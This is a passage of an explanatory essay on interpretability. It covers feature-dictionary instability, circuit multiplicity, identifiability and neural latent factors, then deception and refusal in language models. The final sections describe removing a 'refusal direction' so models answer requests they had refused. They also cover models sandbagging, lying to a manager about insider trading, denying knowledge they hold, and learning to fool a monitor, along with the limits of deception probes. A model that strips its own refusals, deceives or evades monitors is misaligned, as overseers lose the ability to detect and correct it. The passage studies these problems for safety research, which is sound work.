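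The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a subspace, and the subspace from one seed's dictionary described the unstable directions of another's almost as well as its own. If a network represents something in a plane, as with the days of the week, any two axes can describe a point in that plane, so each seed may lead to different axes.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The explanation is less certain for GPT-2, because the unstable directions there have an effective dimension about 60 per cent of the layer's, and two subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every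 unstable latent arises this way.

### Randomised networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models and on copies with random weights, a difference that should affect the results. A language model then described each latent, and they measured how well the description predicted where the latent was active. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. When every occurrence of a token received fresh random noise as its input, the scores fell almost to chance.

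The latents still differed between trained and random networks. In the random networks, they mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained ones they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The interpretability score didn't reflect this difference. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, and a latent that responds to one token is easy to describe. Stability was more sensitive to training in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, where the share of stable latents fell sharply when they randomised GPT-2.

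*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested. The paper recommends comparing a trained network's score with scores from randomised copies. With 100 copies, the p-value is

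(1 + number of copies that score at least as high)/101

The paper applied this test to probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of the model. Among probes for parts of speech, only those on the middle layers passed. When a probe fails the test, its score isn't evidence that training put the information there. The trained network may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the words and survives random layers.

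### Many explanations of one small network

Circuits, the parts of a network that researchers think produce a behaviour, raise the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit. They found 85 circuits that each did the task perfectly alone. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also proposed two algorithms and looked for ways to match each one to the network. They found 159 matches that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

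Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. Nobody knows how these two effects combine in a language model.

Some of this multiplicity arises because the criteria for an explanation are too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two neurons, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the output, so all three count as perfect circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B and excludes the full description. Interventions can rule out both partial circuits. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the output becomes 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to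 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. However, the 159 matches in the other network had already passed interventions, so interventions don't always leave a single explanation.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change with the sample of prompts. They drew 100 new samples from the same prompts, with repetition, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured agreement between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Agreement averaged 0.56 across three language models and three tasks, compared with about 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

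Changing the search method could reduce the agreement to less than 0.1. But the circuits in those comparisons had at most 33 connections, so a few differences could lower the agreement a lot, and many of the circuits were poor explanations of the model. On a task that involved identifying who received an object, every circuit found in one Llama model disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Disagreement among poor explanations isn't evidence that there are several good ones. Méloux and colleagues similarly accept that instability is consistent with the lack of a unique answer but doesn't prove it.

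### Why data alone cannot identify the variables

Identifiability is the property that the evidence and stated assumptions fix an answer uniquely, or up to harmless changes. It fails for features if we assume only that activations are a linear function of some hidden factors. Let **h** be the activation, **c** the factors and A the matrix that combines them. For any invertible matrix L,

**h** = A**c** = (AL)(L⁻¹**c**)

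The factors L⁻¹**c** therefore fit every activation exactly as well as **c** does, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish the two sets. This is the redescription problem from the examples of the shed and the two particles. Allowing non-linear functions adds more alternatives. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites proofs that nobody can recover hidden factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

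The usual goal is to identify the factors up to reordering and rescaling, which preserve what it means to set one variable on its own. If the true factors are c₁ and c₂, then −3c₂ and 2c₁ is an acceptable answer, because changing either number while holding the other fixed changes only one true factor. If the answer is instead c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂, changing one while holding the other fixed changes both true factors.

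Causal representation learning studies which assumptions make causal variables identifiable. One option is to collect data under different interventions on the factors. Another is to assume sparsity, which works for ordinary dictionaries if their directions overlap little enough. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) say in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness may violate this condition, and they use pairs of texts instead.

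### Sparse shift autoencoders

A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the difference between two activations. In Joshi and colleagues' example, the activations come from the texts "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three of their five concepts. The autoencoder has to reconstruct the difference using as few changes as possible, without labels showing which concepts changed.

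An example with two concepts shows why this works. Suppose that only the first concept changes in some pairs, by an amount *s*, and only the second in others, by an amount *t*.

| Pair | Change in the true factors | Change in their sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| First concept changes | *s*, 0 | *s*, *s* |
| Second concept changes | 0, *t* | *t*, −*t* |

Describing each pair takes one non-zero number with the true factors and two with their sum and difference. Any other mixture takes more numbers on average than the true factors, so the sparsest exact description recovers the factors up to reordering and rescaling. If both concepts changed in every pair by unrelated amounts, all descriptions would generally need two numbers, so sparsity couldn't separate them.

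The general proof makes four assumptions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there are no more of these concepts than dimensions.
- The observed changes cover every direction in the space of those concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same include changes in all the others, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

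The method can separate three concepts if each combination of two concepts changes in some pairs while the third stays fixed, so no concept has to change alone. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them, however much data it receives.

Joshi and colleagues matched the learned variables to known concepts in Gemma 2 2B and calculated the average correlation. On an artificial dataset with correlated concepts, sparse shift autoencoders scored 0.90 and the best standard dictionary scored 0.58. On prompts about refusing requests, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61. The advantage is clear where the researchers controlled which concepts changed, but can be very small elsewhere. The experiments also differ from the proof, which assumes that the number of varying concepts is known and uses an exact count of the changes. The researchers used more variables than there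 were varying concepts and penalised the total size of the changes.

### The geometry each dictionary assumes

Standard dictionaries also rest on assumptions, though researchers usually leave them unstated. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) derive these assumptions from the region of activation space in which a latent is active. With a penalty on latent values or with JumpReLU, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose the value along a direction is 0 when two concepts are both absent, 1 when only the first is present and 2 when only the second is present. A single threshold can isolate the second concept but not the first, whose value lies between the other two.

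A TopK dictionary keeps only the k latents with the largest values for each activation, so the region where a latent is active also depends on the other latents. This suits concepts that differ in angle. But k is the same for every activation, which doesn't suit a mixture of one-dimensional concepts and two-dimensional ones such as the weekday. Hindupur and colleagues found that dictionaries missed concepts that violated the dictionaries' assumptions, both in artificial data and in activations from real models.

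Methods can also differ in whether they treat concepts as directions or as points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that this choice determines what it means to recover a curved shape such as the weekday circle. A dictionary of directions succeeds if a fixed group of latents spans the plane containing the circle, while a dictionary of points succeeds if its latents mark points spaced around the circle, for example one per day. Both dictionaries could therefore describe the days correctly with quite different latents.

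### Stating the assumptions behind a claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* asks researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer their question), the interventions they allow, and the equivalence class (the set of hypotheses that their evidence can't distinguish). For the claim that a latent controls tense, the estimand might be the average change in the probability of a past-tense verb when researchers raise the latent by 1 on a given set of texts. The equivalence class would include every other account of the layer that predicts the same results.

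The class depends on the available tests. In the paper's example, two iron filings look and weigh the same, but one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that using fewer tests can't make an explanation unique, because removing a test never rules out an explanation that passed the others. It recommends reporting the whole class when the evidence doesn't single out one explanation.

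In *Position*, Lin and Liu similarly ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions that support it, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, and five treated a measure such as faithfulness to the model's output as sufficient support for a causal claim. They also report finding no such section in a second audit of 30 papers, but its two coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't have seen one in the main text.

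A pragmatist can reasonably reply that a feature which reliably steers a model is useful whether or not it is unique, as long as people use it only in tested conditions. Identifiability matters more for predicting what the feature will do in other conditions. For example, Joshi and colleagues learned a direction for changing English to French from words about occupations, and it transferred better to words for household objects than directions from standard feature dictionaries did.

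### From instability to artifact

A latent that doesn't reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed may still correspond to something real. Each dictionary may include only some of the network's features, which would explain why the latent for country names in legal citations was easy to interpret but had no match. Two dictionaries may also describe the same plane with different axes. Similarly, a network with two sufficient pathways has more than one working circuit.

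Stability doesn't prove that a feature is real, either. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives essentially the same answer on every run, but those directions can mix several causes. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, so the same kind of error can recur across dictionaries. The 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 were also trained on the same texts in the same order, so comparing them can't reveal a bias that comes from the texts.

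Adding a particular vector to an activation has the same effect on the output whichever dictionary the vector came from, so a latent can support a true causal claim about its vector even if no other dictionary contains it. The dictionary only determines what counts as held fixed, as with the two descriptions of the shed. A claim that the network itself treats the latent as a unit needs further evidence, such as later layers that read its direction separately from the others in the same subspace.

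## Latent factors in recordings of brain activity

Neuroscientists also describe large networks with a few variables computed from many units. A recording from motor cortex, the part of the brain most responsible for voluntary movement, may cover hundreds of neurons, most of which respond to a mixture of variables. From the 1980s, researchers looking for the quantity these neurons represent found neurons whose activity correlated with the direction, speed or force of a movement, with muscle activity and with posture. Yin, Guan and colleagues point out in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2026) that researchers found neurons tuned to as many variables as they tested, because the variables are often correlated. Many researchers now start from the correlations among the neurons and summarise these with latent factors.

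### From correlated neurons to factors

The simplest factors are principal components, the directions of greatest variation. Factor analysis also separates the variation that neurons share from the variation of each neuron alone. Its model is

**u** = Λ**z** + **μ** + noise

where **u** lists how often each neuron fired in a short interval, **z** lists the factors, Λ contains the weight of each factor on each neuron, and **μ** lists the neurons' averages. The noise is independent for each neuron. Suppose three neurons share one factor, with weights 1, −1 and 1. If the factor rises by 2, the first and third neurons rise by 2 and the second falls by 2, apart from noise.

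A neural manifold is the region of activity space that contains most of the population's activity. In the example it is a line, and in studies of reaching it typically has about ten dimensions. The data determine this subspace but not the axes within it, as with the hidden factors behind a network's activations.

Researchers calculate a factor's value as a weighted sum of the recorded neurons' activity, so the factor and that activity overlap logically, even though the equation makes the factor look like a cause. A factor can be a separate cause only if it stands for something else, such as input that several recorded neurons receive from unrecorded ones. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* gives two possible reasons why so few factors are enough. The connections between neurons may restrict their activity, or laboratory tasks may be too simple to require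 more variety. Recordings alone can't show which is right, or whether the factors affect behaviour.

### Remapping a brain-computer interface

A brain-computer interface turns recorded neural activity into movement, such as that of a cursor. The experimenters know exactly which neurons control the cursor, and they can change the rule for how activity moves it. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) used such an interface to test whether a manifold limits what an animal can learn.

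Two monkeys moved a cursor to one of eight targets using 85 to 91 recorded units in motor cortex. (A unit is the signal from one electrode, which may combine several neurons.) Each day, the researchers estimated ten factors and calculated the cursor's velocity from them. They then changed the rule in one of two ways:

- In a within-manifold change, they shuffled the ten factors before calculating the velocity. The cursor responded to the same patterns of activity as before, but moved differently.
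- In an outside-manifold change, they shuffled the units before calculating the factors. To control the cursor well, the monkey had to produce patterns that these units did not normally produce.

Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together, and the cursor's velocity is n₁ + n₂. If the rule changes to −(n₁ + n₂), which is a change within the manifold, the monkey only has to raise the neurons' activity where it used to lower it. Under the rule n₁ − n₂, the cursor doesn't move until the monkey activates one neuron without the other. The changes in the experiment were milder because the researchers chose rules that left the monkeys some control.

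The monkeys had 600 or 400 trials to learn each new rule. Both monkeys learned significantly more after within-manifold changes (42 sessions) than after outside-manifold changes (54 sessions). When the original rule returned, their performance briefly worsened after a within-manifold change, a usual sign of learning, but not after an outside-manifold change. The two kinds of change made control equally difficult at first and required similar adjustments to individual units. For one monkey, the researchers also matched the number of possible rules at 3,628,800 of each kind.

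Neurons therefore can't take arbitrary combinations of values, at least when the animal has to produce them within a few hours. The factors may not be able to either. Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) describes a follow-up by Golub, Yu and others, which found that short-term learning reuses existing patterns. The monkeys may have connected familiar patterns to new movements without producing any new combination of factor values.

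The experimenters also changed the rule for the cursor rather than intervening on the neurons directly. Stimulating the neurons with an electrode might produce a pattern that the monkey can't produce itself. The factors moved the cursor because the researchers built the interface that way, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same factors move an arm. Sadtler and colleagues conclude that such factors can reveal "causal constraints" on neural activity, and the experiment supports this. They suggest more tentatively that shared patterns may be better candidates than single neurons for the basic units of voluntary control.

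### Reversing a sequence of neural states

Even if an animal can reach every point on a manifold, it may not be able to visit the points in every order. Oby, Batista, Yu and others tested this in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025). According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025), they gave monkeys feedback on their own neural activity through a cursor. The monkeys had to move the cursor along paths that followed the natural sequence of activity and along paths that ran backwards or sideways. Even after extended practice, they found it nearly impossible to depart from the natural sequence. In *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity*, Pecchia quotes Yu as saying that the sequences are "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale".

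Suppose two factors normally pass through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), in that order. The monkey can reach all three states, but it may be unable to go back from (1, 1) to (0, 0) through (1, 0). This restriction doesn't violate independent settability, because it comes from how one state causes the next and not from a definition. However, a causal model of the factors then needs separate variables for different times.

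Yin and colleagues studied two people with paralysis who controlled a cursor. One participant took 0.43 seconds on average to reach a target when the cursor was fast and 1.91 seconds when it was slow. Both kinds of movement began from similar neural states. After an initial burst of change, the activity slowed by about 92 per cent and stayed nearly steady, while still indicating the direction of the target. The initial state therefore didn't determine how the activity would unfold, and the researchers infer that motor cortex receives further input during the movement. If so, a model that includes only the recorded factors leaves out this input, which is one of the causes of the activity.

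They also suggest that nothing constrains the paths between points on the manifold. Their experiment does not establish this, because the participants prolonged a state but did not have to run a sequence backwards. The results are therefore compatible with the monkeys' failure to reverse a sequence.

### More factors in harder tasks

The number of factors depends on the task. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues, 2025), two trained monkeys pushed on a fixed handle to make an icon follow a moving path. They pushed in only one direction, but the force had to follow 11 or 12 different patterns, such as slow ramps and fast oscillations. In recordings of 1,257 and 864 neurons, the researchers needed more than 75 principal components to explain 90 per cent of the variance, while four were enough for the spinal neurons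 that drive the muscles. *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats* similarly finds several times as many dimensions as studies of constrained movements had reported.

Another method, which separates factors that are active at different times, found about 25 factors in each monkey. Most were active only during some force patterns. The monkeys also learned an upside-down version of the task, and their neural activity differed between the two versions even when the force was the same. Amematsro and colleagues conclude that motor cortex activity mainly reflects which learned subskill is in use.

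Variance was also a poor measure of importance. One direction in activity space predicted the force almost perfectly in both monkeys, but accounted for at most 13 per cent of the variance in one and 7 per cent in the other. Keeping only the components with the most variance could therefore discard much of what matters for the movement.

This weakens the idea of a single fixed manifold and suggests that the ten factors in simpler experiments partly reflect the tasks. It doesn't undermine Sadtler and colleagues' result, because they didn't claim to know the true number of dimensions, and their estimates ranged from 4 to 16 on different days. Amematsro and colleagues accept that a low-dimensional manifold is still a useful description within one subskill.

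### Stimulation along and across factors

Stimulating neurons directly is closer to an intervention on a factor than changing the rule that controls a cursor is. In optogenetics, researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and activate them with a laser or lamp.

*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* tests a model fitted to recordings from mice that were watching other mice fight. In the model, one factor, *x*₁, holds its value for a long time, while another, *x*₂, fades quickly. The long-lasting states form a line attractor, a line of states where activity tends to stay. When the researchers activated neurons associated with *x*₁, each pulse of light moved the activity along the line. The activity then fell only partway back, so the effects of successive pulses added up until the third. Pulses to neurons associated with *x*₂ produced only brief responses.

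The model predicted this difference from observation alone, which is good evidence that it captured something about the circuit. The limit after three pulses also suggests that *x*₁ has a restricted range. The experiment shows how the circuit holds a value, but not how that value affects the mouse's behaviour.

*Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* reports an effect on behaviour. Mice had learned to avoid a place where they received shocks. Stimulating neurons tagged during that experience made the mice show the same avoidance in an environment where they had never been shocked. The stimulation also shifted the population's activity in a low-dimensional space. Because the same stimulation caused both changes, the result can't show that the shift in the latent factors caused the avoidance.

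Researchers can separate the possibilities by comparing stimulation that changes the relevant factors with stimulation that changes other patterns. A seminar announcement from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre describes optogenetic and electrical stimulation of monkeys' motor cortex during rapid reaches, to test whether the circuit can produce arbitrary patterns or only those the task needs. Yin and colleagues describe a related claim in the literature that stimulation disrupts a movement if and only if it alters activity in the subspace where the task's dynamics take place.

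Even this result would fit an explanation in terms of neurons. If the muscles respond to n₁ + n₂, adding 1 to both neurons changes the movement, while adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second does not. The sum is a good summary of what affects the movement, but a complete model of the two neurons makes the same prediction. Strong stimulation can also push a brain into states it never normally produces, just as interventions on artificial networks can produce off-distribution activations.

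### Latent circuits

A latent circuit model adds causal connections between the factors. In the version that Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed, the neural activity **y** is Q**x**, where **x** lists a few factors and the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of unit length. The factors change over time according to

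d**x**/dt = −**x** + max(0, w**x** + v**s**)

where w contains the connections between factors, **s** lists the inputs to the task and v their weights. The factors must also produce the right response.

The researchers first fitted the model to an artificial network of 50 units that judged either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The model's eight factors, two each for the cue, colour, motion and choice, explained 96 per cent of the variance in the network's activity. In the fitted circuit, the factor for the "judge motion" cue suppressed the colour factors, and the factor for the other cue suppressed the motion factors.

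A connection between two factors corresponds to a pattern of connections between units. Suppose factor A raises units 1 and 2 equally and factor B raises units 3 and 4 equally. If each factor's direction has unit length, its two nonzero weights are each about 0.71. Weakening the connection from A to B by 1 then means weakening each of the four connections from units 1 and 2 to units 3 and 4 by 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5.

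Langdon and Engel weakened the suppression of colour in this way. As the model predicted, colour began to influence the network's choices when the network should have judged only motion. They also compared two directions that carried information about motion, one from the latent circuit and one from a decoder trained to predict the motion. Stimulation along the first direction shifted the network's choices, but stimulation of the same strength along the second had little effect. A direction can therefore predict a variable well without being the one through which the variable affects behaviour, much like the discriminative directions in parasite features.

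These experiments were possible because researchers can access every unit and connection in an artificial network. The researchers also fitted the model to recordings of 727 and 574 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing the same task. The fitted model again showed suppression of the irrelevant information, but its factors accounted for only 11 and 7 per cent of the total variance. When the researchers removed the connections between factors, the model identified a different subspace with less suppression in the same data.

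The researchers couldn't test the two by stimulating the monkeys' brains, so they looked at trials where the monkeys chose wrongly. The suppression was weaker on those trials, as we would expect if it helps the monkeys choose correctly. This supports the latent circuit, but it is still a correlation, and something else could have both weakened the suppression and caused the mistakes.

### Factors as variables and as descriptions

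On one reading, factors are real variables of the circuit. They predict what an animal can learn and the effects of some stimulation, and they may also be more stable than individual neurons. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) argues that a network can keep stable representations of its latent variables while the activity of individual neurons varies. If so, a causal claim about a factor could remain true after the corresponding claim about any particular neuron became false.

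On the other reading, only the neurons are causes, and factors are a convenient way to describe them. Stimulation acts on cells, and cells pass signals to other cells, so no step involves a separate factor. But the same argument would rule out temperature as a cause, because molecules produce the effects we attribute to it. A better test, from causal abstraction, is whether different neural patterns with the same factor values have the same effect.

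In Sadtler and colleagues' interface, the factors alone determine how the cursor moves. With 90 units and ten factors, activity can vary in 80 dimensions without affecting the factors or the cursor. To test whether the same is true of an arm, somebody would have to produce the same factor values through different neurons and compare the movements. If the movements differed, setting the factors would be an ambiguous manipulation, like setting total cholesterol.

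Recordings also sample only a small fraction of the brain's neurons. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* suggests that thousands of neurons may be enough to read out the current state almost optimally, but that predicting how that state will develop over several seconds may take millions. A factor could therefore indicate the present movement well even if the model omits most of the causes of the factor's next value.

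### The cognitive ontology debate

The labels on factors raise another problem of variable choice. Langdon and Engel's factors stand for "context" and "choice" because the researchers built the model around the task's inputs and responses. Woodward mentions a debate among cognitive neuroscientists, including Lenartowicz and colleagues, about "cognitive ontology", the list of mental variables the field should use. Many of them suspect that the present list is unprincipled and hinders causal understanding. Woodward's own examples of the wider problem include whether intelligence is one variable or several, and whether "risk-taking" is a single tendency whose genetic causes one could look for.

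Neural evidence could help revise the list of variables. If one kind of brain stimulation changed people's willingness to gamble but not to take physical risks, and another kind did the reverse, that would be a reason to replace "risk-taking" with two variables. Different neural patterns alone would be a weaker reason, because two patterns can have the same effect on behaviour. A shared pattern doesn't establish a single variable, because a factor can combine quantities that usually vary together in the tasks tested but might separate in a new one.

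## Deception and refusal as candidate variables

A label such as "risk-taking" can cover two variables, and so can the labels that matter for AI safety. If a language model had one internal variable for deception, its developers could check that variable instead of relying on what the model writes.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in somebody else to bring about some outcome. This definition involves a belief, an aim and an audience, and familiar examples combine them differently.

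| Behaviour | Does the model say something it believes is false? | Does it aim to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to a supervisor | yes | yes |
| Leaving out a damaging fact | no | yes |
| Playing a liar in a story | only in the story | usually not |
| Failing a test on purpose (sandbagging) | often | yes |
| Repeating a mistake from its training data | no | no |

In one common test, a model plays a trading bot that acts on an inside tip and then has to tell its manager whether it had one. Suppose it lies. We could switch the deception off by removing its aim to mislead, and it would then presumably admit to the tip. We could also make it believe that it never had a tip, and it would still deny having one, but sincerely. Switching deception off therefore has no single effect on the answer, just as setting total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease.

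Smith and colleagues also distinguish levels of deception, based on a classification of animal behaviour. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues expect, by default, that simpler kinds of deception have separate mechanisms.

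### The refusal direction

Refusal is an easier case, because we can usually tell from a reply whether the model refused. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls it. They found the direction by averaging a model's activations over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. If **r** is this direction at unit length, removing it changes an activation **h** to

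**h** − (**r**·**h**)**r**

With the direction removed, models answered requests they had refused before. With the direction added, they refused harmless requests.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to search for directions with these two effects, with a penalty for changing the answers to harmless requests. The new directions had fewer side effects. Removing the original direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the new one lowered it only to 56.7. So the original direction, the difference between the two averages, contained something besides refusal.

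They then searched for cones of such directions. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions in which no weight is negative. If the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from three families, although more of the directions worked poorly in cones with more dimensions.

Removing one of two perpendicular directions also weakened the other in later layers, so the two were not independent. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore call two directions representationally independent only if removing either leaves the activation's cosine similarity to the other unchanged in every layer examined. They found several approximately independent directions that controlled refusal better than random directions, although those found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more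 of them together suppressed refusal more than removing the original direction.

### Several directions and one variable

These results refute the claim that only one direction controls refusal, but refusal could still be one variable. Suppose a model refuses when *h*₁ + *h*₂ is at least 3, and a harmful request gives the activation (2, 2).

| Direction removed | New activation | Sum | Refuses? |
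|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | 4 | yes |
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | no |
| (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | no |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.32, −0.24) | 0.08 | no |

Every direction in this two-dimensional cone controls refusal. The two axes are independent, but later layers use only their sum, so several independent directions may be separate causes of one refusal variable.

Other evidence suggests that the directions differ in what they affect. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled several directions from a cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. With few samples, this worked better than removing a single direction and sampling the same number of replies. So the best direction seems to vary from prompt to prompt, possibly because different directions represent different reasons for refusing.

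*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, found that one direction separated harmful from harmless requests in English and, by a smaller margin, in other languages. It describes refusal across languages as "effectively one-dimensional". In its lowest tier of languages, this direction hardly separated the two. *Minionese* attributes the failure to an earlier step, in which the models no longer represent the request as harmful. This suggests at least two variables in sequence, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. However, the study fitted its directions to recorded activations, which shows how many dimensions predict refusal, and the number that control it may differ.

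### Probes for deceptive intent

Most work on detecting deception uses linear probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe an influential design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025:

1. Tell a model to pretend to be an honest person, or a deceptive one.
2. Feed it the same factual statement as its reply in both cases.
3. Record the activations during the reply, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true.
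4. Train the probe to predict which instruction the model received.

The usual measure of a deception probe, AUROC, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive reply a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe achieved an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets that included sandbagging and concealed insider trading. Its training examples contained neither, so the result is good evidence that some information carries over from simple pretence to more elaborate deception.

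This kind of probe doesn't always carry over to new datasets. Natarajan and colleagues tested one on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets, and it averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 when the model had clear instructions to lie, 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on one part of MASK, a dataset in which models are under pressure to lie. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. By contrast, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations nearly always contained something that separated honest replies from deceptive ones, but it differed between datasets and may sometimes have had little to do with deception.

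Natarajan and colleagues next trained probes with instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, forgery and concealment. The best single probe, chosen on a few held-out examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is inflated because they chose after seeing the results. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. They also generated test data for each type, and the matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 types. The scores of the 16 probes fell into four groups, so there may be fewer internal variables than types of deception.

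In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson and told to protect the company's reputation truthfully answered a question about faults in the 737 MAX. The general probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for outright lies classed it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

### Belief, truth and the wording of a denial

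We could instead detect a lie by looking for a conflict between what a model says and what it believes. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raised an early objection to this approach. They tested probes meant to recognise true statements, and the probes misclassified negations of statements they had been trained on. A probe isn't measuring truth if it classes both "the whale is large" and "the whale is not large" as true.

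Researchers can add negated statements to the training data, but a probe may then rely on another clue, such as how probable the text is. The failure also doesn't prove that models lack beliefs. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a model if that helps predict its behaviour, and on that view a belief need not correspond to any easily found internal state.

Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, avoids some of the difficulty by defining a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) points out that the collection's datasets differ both in what the lie is about and in why the model lies. In one, a model claims an identity it believes is false. In another, researchers fine-tuned a model to know the user's gender but deny knowing it.

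In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied the benchmark's hardest dataset, in which models deny knowing answers they know. The benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12 on Llama 3.3 70B. A similar probe on the model's middle layer ranked these lies well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

Even a good ranking is weak evidence here, because 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowing the answer scores 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They tested persona directions, calculated by subtracting a model's average activation in honest roles from its average in deceptive ones. At Llama's middle layer, none of these directions separated the lies from the identically worded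 honest replies better than random directions might.

They also built a knowledge direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They added the same denials after every question, then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, did so narrowly in a third, and failed in the fourth. The questions may be a confounder, because a text classifier could tell the two groups apart 95 per cent of the time.

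A lie of this kind requires both a denial and knowledge of the answer. If each counts as 1, an honest answer and an honest denial both score 1, while a lie scores 2. We could therefore detect the lie from these two variables, without a variable for deception. Al Zami and colleagues combined a persona direction with the knowledge direction in roughly this way. The sum ranked lies across the benchmark better than a trained probe at the same depth in all four models, although in one model both were close to guessing. The sum is still far from reliable, since with thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies in any model.

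### Labels without ground truth

All these scores assume that researchers have labelled the examples correctly. Smith and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds for current examples of strategic deception.

- A deceptive reply may be a learned reflex. In one experiment, a model learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It described disfavoured applicants more critically, which could reflect a plan to fool the monitor or just a habit that training had rewarded.
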